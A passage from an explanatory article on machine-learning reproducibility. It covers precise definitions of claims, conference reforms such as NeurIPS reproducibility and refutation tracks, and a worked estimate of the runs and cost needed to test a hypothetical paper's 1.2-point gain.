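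Researchers can also define their terms more carefully. Herrmann and colleagues cite the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wanted scientists to be able to measure a concept in every situation where they use it. InstaHide's inventors said that their method kept training data private, but the security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in 2020 that they never defined "private". Without a definition, nobody could write a paper proving that they had broken the method.

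The invented paper has the same fault when it says the new method "generalises better". The authors could instead predict an average gain of at least 0.5 points on public collections of 10,000 to a million everyday photographs, for networks with up to 50 million weights and with 50 tuning attempts per method. Another group could then draw collections at random from a list and find the prediction false.

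This definition would make the statistics valid, but only for that list. Hospital X-rays are not on it, so a doctor would have no more reason than before to expect the method to work on them. Precise definitions can leave out what matters most. Theorists' definition of ρ-replicability, for example, requires that outputs be identical, not that they be correct.

### Which conferences have changed

Most of these remedies require work that reviewers have tended not to reward, so reformers also want conferences to provide a venue for it. Some had done so by late 2026.

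| Reform | Where |
|---|---|
| Code policy | ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 |
| Reproducibility checklist | NeurIPS 2019, then adapted versions at ICML 2020 and EMNLP 2020, a language-processing conference |
| Reproducibility track | The main recommender-systems conference from 2020; SIGIR, on information retrieval, by 2022; NeurIPS 2026 |
| Track for datasets and evaluation | NeurIPS from 2021 |
| Preregistration | A workshop at NeurIPS 2021 |
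| Negative results | The workshop series "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" and its online repository |
| Refutations track | Proposed in 2025 |

Most recently, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track in 2026. The organisers say no major machine learning conference had previously given reproducibility research a dedicated venue. They welcome failed and successful reproductions equally, as well as studies that test published claims in new settings.

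NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment. The journal TMLR must accept each paper first, and the papers appear in TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's.

Such a track might still miss the kind of problem that the critique of the min-p sampler raised. Much of the critique concerned results that the original authors had left out or described too favourably, and someone could reproduce every number in the paper without noticing either problem. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore want a separate track for refutations and critiques, where reviewers would judge how important and well supported a criticism is and the criticised authors could reply.

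They argue that conferences have no standard way to attach corrections to a paper and cannot force authors to withdraw it. Reviewers have only a few weeks, often too little time to find a deep flaw. One of their examples is a paper on private training data that won an award at ICML 2022. Critics replied that its method was no more private than a naive alternative, and that its proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove. Their reply appeared as a preprint, which ICML did not review.

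Schaeffer and colleagues concede that much of their evidence is anecdotal. The main machine learning conferences have sometimes accepted critical papers, including the one that tested the explanation of batch normalisation and, as Schaeffer and colleagues mention, another that won an award. A refutations track could also attract petty attacks, and refutations can be wrong. Review by independent experts would still improve on arguments over Twitter, where a critic's follower count may matter more than the evidence.

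A new conference track does not automatically change what reviewers value. NeurIPS created a track for datasets and benchmarks because the usual criteria did not suit such work. Raff and Farris report that in the track's first year, several reviewers still complained that papers had no new algorithms. By 2026 the track, now called Evaluations & Datasets, had its own reviewing guidelines.

Training might change reviewers more slowly but more thoroughly. Herrmann and colleagues cite a survey of 101 American undergraduate programmes in data science, all of which included an introductory statistics course. They doubt that this is enough and want courses on designing and analysing experiments. The reproducibility challenge already provides some of this training, because many participants took part as coursework, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. Psychology's experience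 is a reason not to expect too much from training alone.

### What a full check of the 1.2-point claim would take

Researchers could combine the remedies in one test of the invented paper. Before starting, they would define the population of photograph collections and publish their design. They would then check whether the gain survives a fair comparison on the original benchmark and whether it appears on other collections.

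The original network also had an extra layer, so the first stage needs four versions: the usual and the new order of photographs, each with and without the layer. If every version gets 50 tuning runs, scored on validation data, and 16 final runs with new seeds, scored on fresh photographs, the total is 264 runs. At least three independent teams should do this with their own code. A single team could make the same programming error in every run, and if only two teams took part and disagreed, nobody would know which to believe. The inventors could advise every team on settings without seeing the test results.

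For the second stage, the researchers must calculate how many collections they need. If the measured gain varies between collections with a standard deviation of s, and the true average gain is δ, the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/δ)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. If s is 1.5 points and δ is 1.2, n is about 12, and a correction for small samples raises it to 15. If the true average gain is only 0.5 points, n rises to 73.

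More seeds would hardly reduce these numbers. With five final runs per method, chance differences between runs add an error of about 0.3 points to the gain on each collection, which is small compared with 1.5. The researchers should therefore spend their money on more collections.

| Stage | Design | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 3 teams × 4 versions × 66 runs | 792 |
| New collections | 15 collections × 2 methods × 55 runs | 1,650 |
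| Total | | 2,442 |

The three teams can divide the new collections, five each, so this stage takes no more work in total than it would for one team. If they hope to detect a gain of 0.5 points, the second stage grows to 8,030 runs.

A university group could afford this with small networks. If each run takes one hour on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour, 2,442 runs cost about $4,900 and take less than half the computing time that the critics of min-p used. The researchers' time would cost much more, though, and might produce only a modest paper.

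At 100 GPU-hours per run, the total rises to about 244,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $490,000. A large company or a consortium could afford this. Scoring the AlgoPerf entries took about 49,240 hours on eight-GPU machines, or some 394,000 GPU-hours. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta and several universities reported the contest.

For a language model that costs $1 million to train, the same design would cost $2.4 billion, so even the leading companies are unlikely to run it. They have to compare methods on smaller models and extrapolate, which is risky when a method's advantage changes with model size, as it did for the fastest optimisers.
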